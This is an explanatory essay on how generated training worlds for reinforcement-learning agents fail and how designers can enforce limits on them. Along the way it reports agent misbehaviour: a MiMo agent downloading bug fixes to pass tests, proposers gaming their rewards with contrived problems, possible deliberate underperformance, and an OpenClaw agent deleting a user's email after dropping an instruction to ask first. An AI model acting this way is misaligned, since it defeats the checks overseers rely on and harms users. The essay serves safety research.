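*RoMA* (2026) measured how often generated tests for robot tasks are faulty. In this system, a test has to fail in the starting state, pass in a constructed goal state, and fail on examples of incomplete work, such as an object that hasn't come to rest. The tests read positions, contacts and speeds directly from the physics simulator, so they can require that the gripper has let go of an object. Of the reports from these checks, 12.9% found a fault. This figure includes both tests that were too lenient and tests that rejected the correct result, so the share a robot could have exploited is smaller.

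The system revised 20.1% of its environments after such a report, and 99.9% of the environments it accepted met all three conditions. A robot may still find a shortcut in the accepted environments. About 14% of them came with no example of incomplete work, and the others typically had two, which may not cover every shortcut.

Tests for computer programs have similar gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training models to write code, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Such errors don't average out over many attempts, because the same wrong program passes the same test every time.

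Removing weak tests seems to help. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes RIVER, a method that discards low-quality environments before training. RIVER used fewer than 30% of the environments in the TMax collection, yet the average gains from training were 106% larger on one benchmark of terminal tasks and 30% larger on another. It can also adjust the reward to encourage useful behaviours, so filtering may not account for all of the improvement. Checking the environments also improved learning in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which covers generated websites, though a major fault there was impossible tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks in the unchecked environments were feasible.

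A faulty test doesn't always lead to more cheating. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared models trained on programming tasks with their original tests, about three per task, to models trained with roughly a hundred generated tests per task. Both groups improved, and with the original tests, the amount of reward given to wrong programs stayed flat during training. This may be because a wrong program that passes three tests is often nearly right and hardly easier to write than a correct one. By contrast, sweeping plates onto the floor is much easier than putting them away, so a robot would probably find that shortcut early and keep using it.

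## Can the learner steer the generator in its own favour?

An adaptive curriculum gives a learner influence over its own training. If the household robot keeps breaking glasses, the next batch of flats may contain more glasses. Such curricula are common, and Li and colleagues count matching a task's difficulty to the agent's ability among the three main ways environments evolve. But training gives the robot an incentive to use this influence only if the later worlds affect the score it learns from.

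The formula for the robot's average return shows the difference. As before, U is the expected return in one world, and Λ gives the share of training that each world θ receives under policy π. The average return is

J(π) = Σ Λ(θ | π) × U(π, θ)

A new habit can change J through U, because the robot acts differently in the same worlds, or through Λ, because the generator produces different worlds. Suppose the robot's return is 0.95 in an easy flat and 0.4 in a harder one. If it spends half its time in each, its average return is 0.675. If a habit led the generator to produce the easy flat 80% of the time, the average would rise to 0.84, although the robot would be no better in either flat.

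Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves out the effect through Λ. It treats the current batch of worlds as fixed and reinforces actions that led to higher returns in those worlds. The habit doesn't raise the return in either flat, so training creates no incentive for it.

### An experiment on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learners start to exploit such effects. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it would not. In the example with two flats, the incentive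 is present but hidden.

In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see.

| Reward now | It defected last time | It cooperated last time |
|---|---|---|
| It defects now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| It cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0 so that the agent would learn only from its immediate reward, which favours defecting. An agent that cooperates fails the test, because it has learned to improve its own future situation.

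Agents trained with a basic learning algorithm almost always defected. When population-based training was added, many agents learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the discount factor were the same. This method trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. A test with a prediction task gave similar results.

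Krueger and colleagues identified two likely causes. First, the selection step can reward results that build up over many moves. Second, an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, so cooperation is correlated with higher current reward. This correlation can matter even without a population. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

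Context swapping is a remedy that rotates the agents through copies of the environment, so that when one agent cooperates, another gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most settings, though small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved the predictions but also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Context swapping did not work well there. These experiments show that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even when the reward stays the same, but not how often this would happen with a generator of training worlds.

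### A separate generator

In OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2, separate models propose the tasks, and the learner trains on the reward from its attempts. The learner influences later tasks but has no direct incentive to influence them. The same is true of the learner in *From Trainee to Trainer*, which chose the settings for its puzzles but earned reward only for its answers.

The Q-learning result suggests that the learner could steer the generator indirectly. The robot's current flats partly reflect its earlier habits, so a learning algorithm that pools rewards from all the flats might reinforce a habit because easy flats came with it. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma could not see its previous move, so this is less likely if the robot can see which kind of flat it is in. Many systems that train language models compare several attempts at the same task, which should also reduce the risk, because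 an easy task raises the scores of all the attempts equally. The only argument for this danger is an analogy with a game that has two actions.

If researchers train several versions of a robot and keep whichever scores highest in its own generated flats, they may select one that scored well because its flats were easy. Testing all the versions on the same fixed tasks avoids this.

### Selection among whole agents

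An algorithm that selects whole agents over many rounds can create an incentive to steer the generator. Suppose a habit lowers a robot's score by 0.1 points in every episode but leads the generator to make its next flat worth 0.3 points more. Training on single episodes discourages the habit because it lowers the score. Over ten episodes, however, the robot loses 0.1 points ten times and gains 0.3 points nine times, for a net gain of 1.7 points. An algorithm that copies the robots with the highest totals will spread the habit.

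This requires each robot to have its own curriculum. If all the robots train on the same flats, they all benefit, but the habit hinders only the robot that has it, so that robot falls behind. Context swapping uses the same principle. POET also selects whole robots, but it compares them on the same obstacle course, so a robot gains no advantage in that comparison by influencing which courses exist. Krueger and colleagues observed the incentive in toy environments, and its extension to generated worlds is an inference.

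*The Trinity* (2026) describes a borderline case in which one model, Claude Opus 5, plays three roles. As Creator it builds simplified training worlds, and as Explorer it acts in them. As Evolver it compares successful and failed attempts and revises the harness, the software that organizes the model's memory, planning and actions. The model's weights never change, so the system works more like selection among agents than like a model that learns by setting itself tasks.

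The Explorer's results shape later worlds, but its harness gains little from this. A fixed version of the harness screens each world for suitable difficulty. To decide whether to adopt new modules from a related harness, the system compares the old and new versions on the same tasks. Other revisions have to pass technical checks but don't have to raise the score. The Creator's modules change when checks find faults in its worlds, and the Creator gets no reward for the Explorer's success or failure.

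The team also measured progress on the original benchmarks rather than in the generated worlds. The average score on the 28 benchmarks used in training rose from 39.1 to 73.2 over four rounds, and easier practice worlds alone could not explain that rise. None of the paper's five experiments tests whether the learner steers the generator, so the argument that it has only a weak incentive to do so depends on the design.

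### One model that writes and solves its own tasks

A model can also earn reward for the tasks it writes. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to write programming puzzles and solve them. To solve a puzzle, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. The only puzzle the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

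The model's reward for writing a puzzle depends on s, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

- if s is 0 or 1, the reward is 0
- otherwise, the reward is 1 − s.

A puzzle gets no reward if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise, the reward is the share of attempts that fail. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once gets 0.875, one solved four times gets 0.5, and one solved seven times gets 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty.

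A Python interpreter also checks each puzzle. The program has to run without errors, avoid certain packages that could harm the system, and give the same output when run twice. The interpreter calculates the correct output, so the model can't gain by marking a wrong answer as correct. The model loses 1 point for a proposal that fails these checks.

Here the incentive to change later tasks is explicit, but it favours harder tasks over easier ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) makes influence itself the goal, and its subtitle describes "Rewarding the Proposer for Where It Moves the Solver".

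In *Absolute Zero*, the model's total reward can rise when it solves fewer puzzles, but training doesn't reinforce wrong answers. The overall objective adds the rewards for writing and solving puzzles, so a puzzle with solve rate s between 0 and 1 earns a total reward of (1 − s) + λs, where λ is the weight on solving. If λ is less than 1, this total falls as the solve rate rises. However, the training procedure credits the writing reward only to the text of the puzzle and the solving reward only to the answers. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) separates the roles further by training two models in turns and holding the solver fixed while it scores the proposer's tasks. A model that understood its training could in principle underperform deliberately to influence its later tasks, but the papers on these systems don't report a case of this.

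Self-play taught a 7-billion-parameter coding model useful skills, raising its average score on mathematics and programming benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. In a related test on a general-purpose model of the same size, rewarding the model for the puzzles it wrote contributed only a small part of the gain. Its score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method, and to 45.4 when it was rewarded only for solving puzzles.

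Zhao and colleagues also report worrying text from a version based on Llama-3.1-8B, whose reasoning in one case included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. The output is unwanted, but it isn't evidence that the model manipulated its puzzles, and the example alone can't show that self-play caused it.

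### When a model's tasks go wrong

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the interpreter's checks matter. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and predict their outputs. In some runs, the model earned reward for correct predictions. In others, the reward for an answer rose with the number of the model's other attempts that agreed with it, whether or not it was correct. The model started at about 14% accuracy.

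| Reward for solving | Final accuracy with checks | Final accuracy without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Agreement among attempts | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

Without the checks, the training data filled with programs whose output was ambiguous, for example because it varied between runs. Even a reward for correct answers then taught the model little. With the agreement reward, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and within about 200 training steps it was earning almost the maximum reward with almost no correct answers. This is clear evidence that a model's score can rise while its self-made training becomes worthless, though it doesn't show that the model wrote bad puzzles to raise its score.

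Pu and colleagues found that this collapse was faster when the proposer's reward used the true answers. They explain that this proposer wrote cleaner puzzles, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to agree. They also repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always give one definite output. There, models rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy without the checks, while models rewarded for agreement still got worse.

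A small leak was hard to notice from accuracy alone. When the filter let through 5% of the programs that failed the checks, accuracy under the agreement reward fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the reward and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. With a 40% leak, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.4%, although the average over several tasks was still slightly above its starting level.

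### SPADE: writing whole environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which *The Trinity* names as the closest earlier work, extended self-play from single puzzles to whole environments. A language model writes a game or a set of software tools as a Python program, including its rules and scoring, along with a hint. The same model then plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. Training in both roles updates the same weights.

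The difference between the two average returns estimates regret. It is small if the model already succeeds without the hint or if the hint doesn't help. Regret makes up 40% of the reward for writing an environment. The other 60% depends on difficulty, with full credit if the model wins between 40% and 60% of the time without the hint. Environments must also pass checks that the code is valid and runs. For software tools, the system also tests whether the environment resets properly, and a language model checks that the tools can meet every success criterion.

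The hint gives the model another way to raise its reward. Suppose the model creates a flat with a combination lock on the cupboard and puts the code only in the hint. The robot always succeeds with the hint and never without it, so the estimated regret is as high as possible, but the robot has nothing useful to learn. The instructions forbid hints that reveal the exact answer, and the flat gets less than full credit for difficulty because the robot never succeeds without the hint.

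Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, when this game reaches a stable outcome, the model performs as well as possible without hints in every valid environment. But the proof assumes each environment comes with a fixed hint, so it doesn't cover a model that chooses hints strategically.

The training run contains some suggestive evidence. In one task about an optical fibre, the hint gave away most of the method, and the average return was 0 without the hint and 1 with it. Over the run, the share of physics environments that stated the relevant formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the environments getting harder. But a reward based on hints would also favour moving information from the task into the hint, and the falling share alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

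Whatever the cause, the 30-billion-parameter model did learn skills that worked outside its training environments. Its average score on eight external benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on the best fixed set of environments.

SPADE's environments became repetitive when the researchers removed the documents that normally provide ideas, such as web pages and textbook passages. At one point the model wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The system shows the model some of its earlier high-regret environments, which may have encouraged the repetition, but the experiment doesn't establish that the maze earned the model an especially high reward.

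### A proposer that learned to game its reward

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found stronger evidence of a proposer exploiting its reward. Its system writes and proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. The proposer and solver start as copies of one model but have separate weights, so a proposer can exploit its reward without sharing weights with the solver.

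The proposer's job was to write easier problems that would help the solver with about 3,300 hard target problems. When its reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the proposer eventually wrote long, contrived statements. In over 80% of them, the solver had to prove that at least one of several claims was true, compared with under 10% of the target problems. These statements were difficult enough to earn reward. The solver got more problems to train on but solved fewer of the targets.

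Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, to score each problem for relevance and clarity. With the Guide, the problems stayed about as short and simple as the targets. The estimated long-run share of solved targets was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This difference is small, given that the estimate varied by about 1.1% when the researchers refitted it to random halves of the data. However, the system with the Guide was ahead throughout training. The researchers had refined the Guide's instructions by looking for flaws in generated problems, so the system still relied on human judgement.

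One proposal would apply the method to physical control, with a language model setting the goal, a model such as Genie generating the world and a vision-language model scoring the attempts. In Lean, the proposer could write useless problems, but it couldn't make a false proof pass. In a Genie world, it could also earn reward for scenes that the vision-language model misjudges or where the physics sometimes fails. For example, if a box jumped into the robot's hand in half of the attempts, the task would appear to have ideal difficulty.

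## How can limits be enforced on worlds that a model makes?

A bad world can do harm only if the learner trains in it. A designer can intervene before the generator exists, while it generates a world, before an episode starts, or while the episode runs. The designer can also limit how often each kind of world appears, contain the computer, and test the trained agent in a different environment. The household robot's rule against people shows where each of these methods fails.

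### Filtering the generator's training data

Deleting every training clip that shows a person would make people rarer in the generator's worlds, but could also make the worlds worse. Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, measured both effects of such a filter on models that generate still images. They treated 131 classes of dogs and similar animals in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as permitted and the other 869 classes as banned. They trained one model on all the classes and another on only the permitted ones.

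When prompted for something banned, the unfiltered model drew it recognisably 67% of the time and the filtered model 2%. But filtering also made pictures of permitted animals worse, lowering a measure of their variety from 0.68 to 0.57 and a measure of their realism from 0.63 to 0.54. The filter removes photographs of banned things, from which a model would also learn about light, snow and camera angles. This filter removed most of the collection, so a narrower one might harm quality less. However, many videos of homes have people in them, so the rule against people could still remove a lot of useful footage.

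Rajan and colleagues' own method keeps the banned images but limits what the model learns from them. It splits a caption such as "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" into the banned object and a neutral remainder, "a dark object resting on sand". One set of weights learns from the banned object and another from the remainder, and the designer removes the first set after training. In the same test, this model never drew a banned object recognisably, and its variety score was 0.70. With a second network design, the method recovered less of the lost variety, scoring 0.60 against 0.71 for the unfiltered model.

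Both approaches need a list of banned things before training starts. *ActErase* (2026) describes filtering and retraining as slow and expensive, and warns that a banned concept can still return through a prompt that seems safe. For the robot, such a prompt might be "a kitchen in the middle of breakfast", which suggests a person without mentioning one.

### Building only from approved parts

If the generator writes code, the designer can list what a world may contain and reject everything else. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026) does this for an environment in which a fire engine has to cross a burning forest. The "model" in the title is a formal description of the environment, not a neural network.

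An expert lists the kinds of tile a map may contain: road, vegetation, water, fire, a start and a goal. The expert then defines the permitted edits, such as replacing fire with road, and the constraints, such as keeping the start in the top-left corner. Every map must also have a solution. A search program makes random edits to a difficult map and looks for a varied set of maps. The software undoes any edit that breaks a constraint.

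The agent practised on six of these maps, from easiest to hardest. It then reached the goal in every test on the hardest map, while an agent trained only on that map never did. Agents trained on random sequences of six maps succeeded 10% of the time after short training and 63% after long training. These results are evidence for a well-ordered curriculum more than for building maps from approved parts, because the study didn't include a generator that could add new kinds of object. The study also used a small grid world with rules written by experts, and the agent's results didn't affect the maps.

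The method still suits the rule against including people, as long as scripts can't call anything outside the list. It also allows varied layouts. A 12-by-12 map with road, vegetation or fire on each tile has 3¹⁴⁴ possible arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁶⁸. But a script could use an approved box to represent a person, as OMNI-EPIC did.

### Checking each world before use

If the generator needs more freedom than a list allows, the designer can inspect each finished world. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* compares several ways to do this for 500 generated websites. Simple rules, such as a test for broken links, took half a minute per site and raised the share of feasible tasks only from 48.6% to 53.2%. The full method also used language models to look for contradictions and missing steps, then repaired what they found. It took 18 minutes per site and raised the share to 94.8%.

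The team also checked the sites during use. Every action that changes a site's database has a list of fields it may alter, and the software rejects any other change. With the full method, 2.8% of updates still broke the site's own rules, compared with 18.7% on unchecked sites. Without the check on updates, 14.3% broke the rules, so inspecting the site beforehand was not enough.

A faulty world may look fine until an agent tries to exploit it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes a "hack agent" that looks for ways to earn reward without doing the task. It found many that the developers had not seen in training. The developers fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses, and they repeated this until it found none. They still audited the learner's behaviour throughout training, since a learner that keeps improving may find shortcuts that the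 hack agent missed.

For the robot, a checker could search each program for person objects, run it, and show pictures of every room to a vision model. At 18 minutes per flat, 10,000 flats would take 3,000 hours of computing, although many machines could share the work.

### What a blind spot does over many rounds

Which breaches a filter misses matters more than how many it misses. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 flats generated from the prompt contains a person, and the curriculum doubles those odds each round. Suppose the designer adds a filter that misses 1% of the flats with people.

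If the misses are random, the filter's effect far outweighs the curriculum's. The curriculum doubles the odds and the filter multiplies them by 0.01, so each round cuts them to a fiftieth of what they were.

Now suppose the filter always recognises 99% of the breaches and never recognises the other 1%, perhaps because the person is asleep under a blanket. These flats start at 1 in 100,000. The filter never removes them, so their odds double every round:

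share after n rounds = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99,999)

| Rounds of selection | No filter | Misses 1% at random | Never recognises 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3,104 | practically 0 | 32 |
| 10 | 50,618 | practically 0 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 97,041 | practically 0 | 24,681 |
| 17 | 99,244 | practically 0 | 56,724 |

The numbers are counts of flats that contain a person, per 100,000 flats that reach the robot. Both filters let one such flat through at the start, so a test on the first batch can't distinguish them. After 17 rounds, one filter lets none through, while more than half of the flats that pass the other contain a person.

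The calculation keeps the original's assumptions, including that variants of a flat with a person keep the person. It applies only if the first batch contains one of the unrecognised flats, and about nine in ten batches of 10,000 would contain none.

A second filter helps if it misses different things. If it catches 99% of what the first one always misses, the remaining breaches start at 1 in 10 million and take 23 or 24 rounds to reach half. A hundredfold improvement therefore adds fewer than seven rounds. If both filters were trained on the same photographs, the second may add none, because both may miss people under blankets. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research, similarly argues that using one model to evaluate another is of little use unless the evaluator is sufficiently independent, and that shared data can make both fail together.

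### Watching a world while it runs

In a neural world, the filter has to check frames as they are generated. Genie 4's guiding model already does this to keep events on plan, but enforcing the rule against people would require another monitor.

Speed is one difficulty. In a Genie 3 world, a filter that needs a second to decide would let about 24 frames through. For image generators, *EDGE-Shield* (2026) covers faster filters that inspect a picture while the model is still removing noise from it. Trained filters also can't recognise a character or a person who became known after their training. *EDGE-Shield*'s filter compares the picture with reference images, so an operator can add a new example without retraining. Once somebody had noticed the gap, the robot's designer could add a picture of someone under a blanket.

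Designers have more time to check a generated world during training than during live use. The wrapper can hold back each frame until the filter approves it, and the delay doesn't affect a simulated robot as long as the generator can pause. The designer can also check the recording after the episode. Reinforcement learning changes the policy only when it processes the recorded attempts, so an episode deleted before then doesn't affect the policy.

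Developers of language models already treat cheating this way. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) excludes confirmed cases from training, while the MiMo developers set their reward to zero. Exclusion is better for the rule against people in generated worlds, because an episode with zero reward still changes the policy and might teach the robot to avoid rooms with people.

A watcher can also restrict what the agent does. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "shield" for small grid worlds, some of which contain lava. Before training, software builds a formal model of the world and calculates the risk of every action in every state. During training, the shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. Shielded agents entered the lava only a few times, while an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept entering the lava throughout training.

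A shield works differently from a penalty for bad actions. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy a constraint on average over its training and still violate it in particular states, especially unfamiliar ones. But to calculate the risk of each action, a shield needs transition probabilities that a program can read, and a Genie world doesn't provide them. The designer could build a rough model of the kitchen to supply them, but the shield would be only as good as that model.

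### Capping how far the curriculum may move

A cap on the curriculum limits how much more common any kind of world can become, so unlike a filter, it doesn't have to detect a breach.

Suppose each world's share of the robot's training is at most c times its share of a reference mix, such as the first batch of flats. The same limit then holds for any group of worlds, including all those with a person. With c = 10, flats with people can grow from 1 in 1,000 to at most 1 in 100, however many rounds follow, and unrecognised breaches from 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 10,000.

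To apply this when new flats are made as variants of existing ones, the program would record which original flat each variant came from. An original and its descendants could together take at most ten places in a batch of 10,000. This would limit the growth of breaches present at the start, but a variant of an empty flat could still gain a person, so new flats would need checking too.

No published experiment appears to use exactly this rule, but *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) tested a related one. The agent had to find a goal in a grid maze while seeing only the tiles next to itself. In the target mazes, green moss tended to lie near the goal and orange lava far from it, so an agent could learn to follow the moss. A small generative model learned what 512 of these mazes had in common and blended pairs of them to produce new ones. Early in training, the curriculum drew almost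 entirely on the original 512, and this restriction loosened steadily.

Curriculum methods without a reference set drifted towards mazes where moss and lava were no longer reliable clues, and their agents did badly on new mazes of the original type. On those mazes, DRED's agent earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method, and on mazes with nine times the area, it solved three times as many.

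One version began with the same 512 mazes and made random edits to whichever scored highest, but its mazes soon drifted away from the original set. A version that used the same editing method but restricted the share of edited mazes early in training did much better. Starting from the right mazes was therefore not enough, which supports limiting the curriculum throughout training, or at least in its early stages. The comparison favours DRED, because the test mazes resembled its reference set. An agent that faces unfamiliar kinds of world might gain less.

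### Isolating the computer

Filters and caps control what the agent experiences, but they don't protect the computer that runs generated code. That protection comes from running the code in a container without network access.

The MiMo report describes an agent that looked up answers when it had network access. When the task was to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, the agent installed a newer version of pytest and read the fix. In other tasks it downloaded the corrected source code or looked up the original discussion of the bug. The developers cut off the network, but the container also held answers in build logs, caches and later versions of the project's history. They had to remove these separately, because a container only blocks access to what is outside it.

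The IQuest-Q1 team also separates tasks from one another and from hidden test data, and intercepts some commands before they run. It bases its blocking rules on cheating it has already observed, so a new trick may get through the first time. Such a trick can do less damage if the wrapper and the scoring program run outside the container.

Isolation does nothing about the content of a world. A flat full of people can run in a perfectly sealed container.

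### Testing the agent elsewhere

The designer can also test the trained agent in a fixed simulator or a real kitchen that the generator had no part in making. This can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. A robot that learned to drop glasses in a generated world where they bounce will break them in a real kitchen, even if the bad physics passed every filter.

Wang and colleagues found such a side effect in the agents they trained in Agent World Model. Their reward penalised any reply that wasn't a correctly formatted tool call, which also discouraged the agent from declining to use a tool. On an outside benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model improved overall, but its score for resisting hallucinations fell from 76.4 to 70.8. They think the formatting reward caused the drop. The generated tasks included no situations where declining was correct, so results on those tasks alone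 would probably not have revealed the problem.

Fixed tests also have faults. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of the human-written TerminalBench 2.0. The audit found that an agent could pass 47 of the benchmark's 89 environments without properly doing the task.

A test of behaviour is also a weak way to enforce the rule against people, because that rule concerns what the robot experiences. If the robot stops and waits the first time a test shows it a simulated person, it has probably met one before, but ignoring the person is little evidence that it hasn't. The test also comes after the robot has learned from its experience, so the designer's main remedy is to return to an earlier version and train again.

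| Method | Can it stop a breach that nobody has thought of? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | no | a new generator for each new rule |
| Approved parts | yes, if the breach needs a part that isn't listed | no new kinds of object |
| Checking before use | rarely | minutes of computing per world |
| Watching during use | rarely | slower worlds, discarded episodes |
| Capping the curriculum | no, but it limits how common the breach becomes | less practice on rare but useful worlds |
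| Isolating the computer | yes, for anything outside the container | no downloads or live data |
| Testing the agent | no, but it may reveal the effects | retraining after a failure |

The cap and the filter work well together because they fail for different reasons. The filter removes most breaches, and the cap stops the rest from multiplying.

### Why one approval may not last

In *Position*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that approving a generator once and then letting it run fails for open-ended systems. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition, in which a system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. Their main concern is agents built on language models, but the definition applies equally to a generator of flats.

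They treat safety as something that can change over time. Let M be what the observer knows at time t, and h(A) the harm that a product A would do. The estimated risk is

R(A) = E[h(A) | M]

and a product is acceptable if R(A) is no more than some threshold ε. An approval fails if a product soon after t meets the threshold and a later one exceeds it. In an open-ended system, the novelty condition makes the early products a poor sample of the later ones.

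The formula describes this failure but doesn't prove that it will happen. A flat can be hard to predict because of its wallpaper and still be harmless. Approval fails only if novelty sometimes leads to danger. The blind-spot calculation shows one way this could happen without any new kind of flat, since selection alone makes an approved mix unacceptable.

Sheth and colleagues also describe an agent called OpenClaw that was working through a user's email and had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the history and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. A rule in a wrapper program would have stayed in force because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

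Their proposed remedies fall into four groups:

- **Oversight:** cheap monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable monitors or to people. The monitors themselves keep learning as the system changes.
- **Constraints:** the system explores only near behaviour that is known to be safe, within a budget for how novel or complex each product may be. Some rules never bend.
- **Adaptive alignment:** developers update the system's training signals as it meets new situations.
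- **Continuous evaluation:** tests change along with the system, and attackers probe the whole process rather than one version of a model.

Sheth and colleagues present these as research directions, not complete solutions. Some fit the household robot well. The novelty budget resembles a cap on the curriculum, and human oversight could address the filter's blind spot. Suppose a person inspects 100 random flats in each round. By round 10, about 1% of the flats contain someone the filter can't detect, and the inspector has a 64% chance of finding at least one of these flats that round. By round 12, the chance is 98%. Random inspection is likely to miss breaches while they are rare and find them as they multiply, as long as people can recognise what the filter can't.

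The strongest objection is that present systems are nothing like this. Sheth and colleagues concede that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed. Many generators have frozen weights, and some experiments are short. Chen and colleagues' learner trained on its puzzles for three rounds, and The Trinity ran for four. After three doublings, the unrecognised breaches would still be only 8 in 100,000. No finite run can establish that a system is open-ended, because the definition refers to an endless future.

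This objection holds for short runs, where a good check at the start may be enough. It is weaker for longer runs, because selection doubles the share of breaches each round even when the model's weights are frozen. Mitsides and colleagues' system for Craftax built new levels on earlier ones well past its hundredth level, and in SPADE the model that writes the environments keeps training. A sensible compromise is to give each approval an expiry date. If the designer accepts a person in one flat in 1,000, breaches that start at 1 in 100,000 stay below that limit for six rounds and exceed it in the seventh, so the next inspection is due by the sixth.

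### What the limits cost in variety

Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their main example is OpenClaw's library of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. The example illustrates how a library can grow faster than it is checked, but it can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

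Some limits improve training by excluding worlds from which an agent would learn nothing useful. Agents learned more from websites after checks had removed the broken tasks, and Garcin and colleagues' agent did better because its mazes stayed close to the reference set.

Variety does have value, though. In Agent World Model, results kept improving as the number of training environments rose from 10 to 100 to 526. In Craftax, the agent lost most of its advantage over ordinary training when the language model could set only the goal of each level. This is the closest available measurement of how much a tight restriction on a generator hurts the agent's performance, but Mitsides and colleagues were testing the value of the language model's freedom, not a safety rule. No published study appears to have measured how banning particular content in generated worlds affects what agents learn there.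 Rajan and colleagues measured a loss of variety in pictures, but no agent trained on them.

For a robot that puts dishes away, leaving out people probably does little harm in itself. The filter's false alarms may do more. Suppose it also rejects 5% of the empty flats because it mistakes coats on hooks, portraits and mirrors for people. That is only one flat in 20, but it may include nearly every flat with a coat in the hall, so the robot may never see a coat in a hall during training. To measure the harm, the designer could train one robot on all the empty flats and another only on those that pass the filter, then test both in real furnished rooms with coats, portraits and mirrors.
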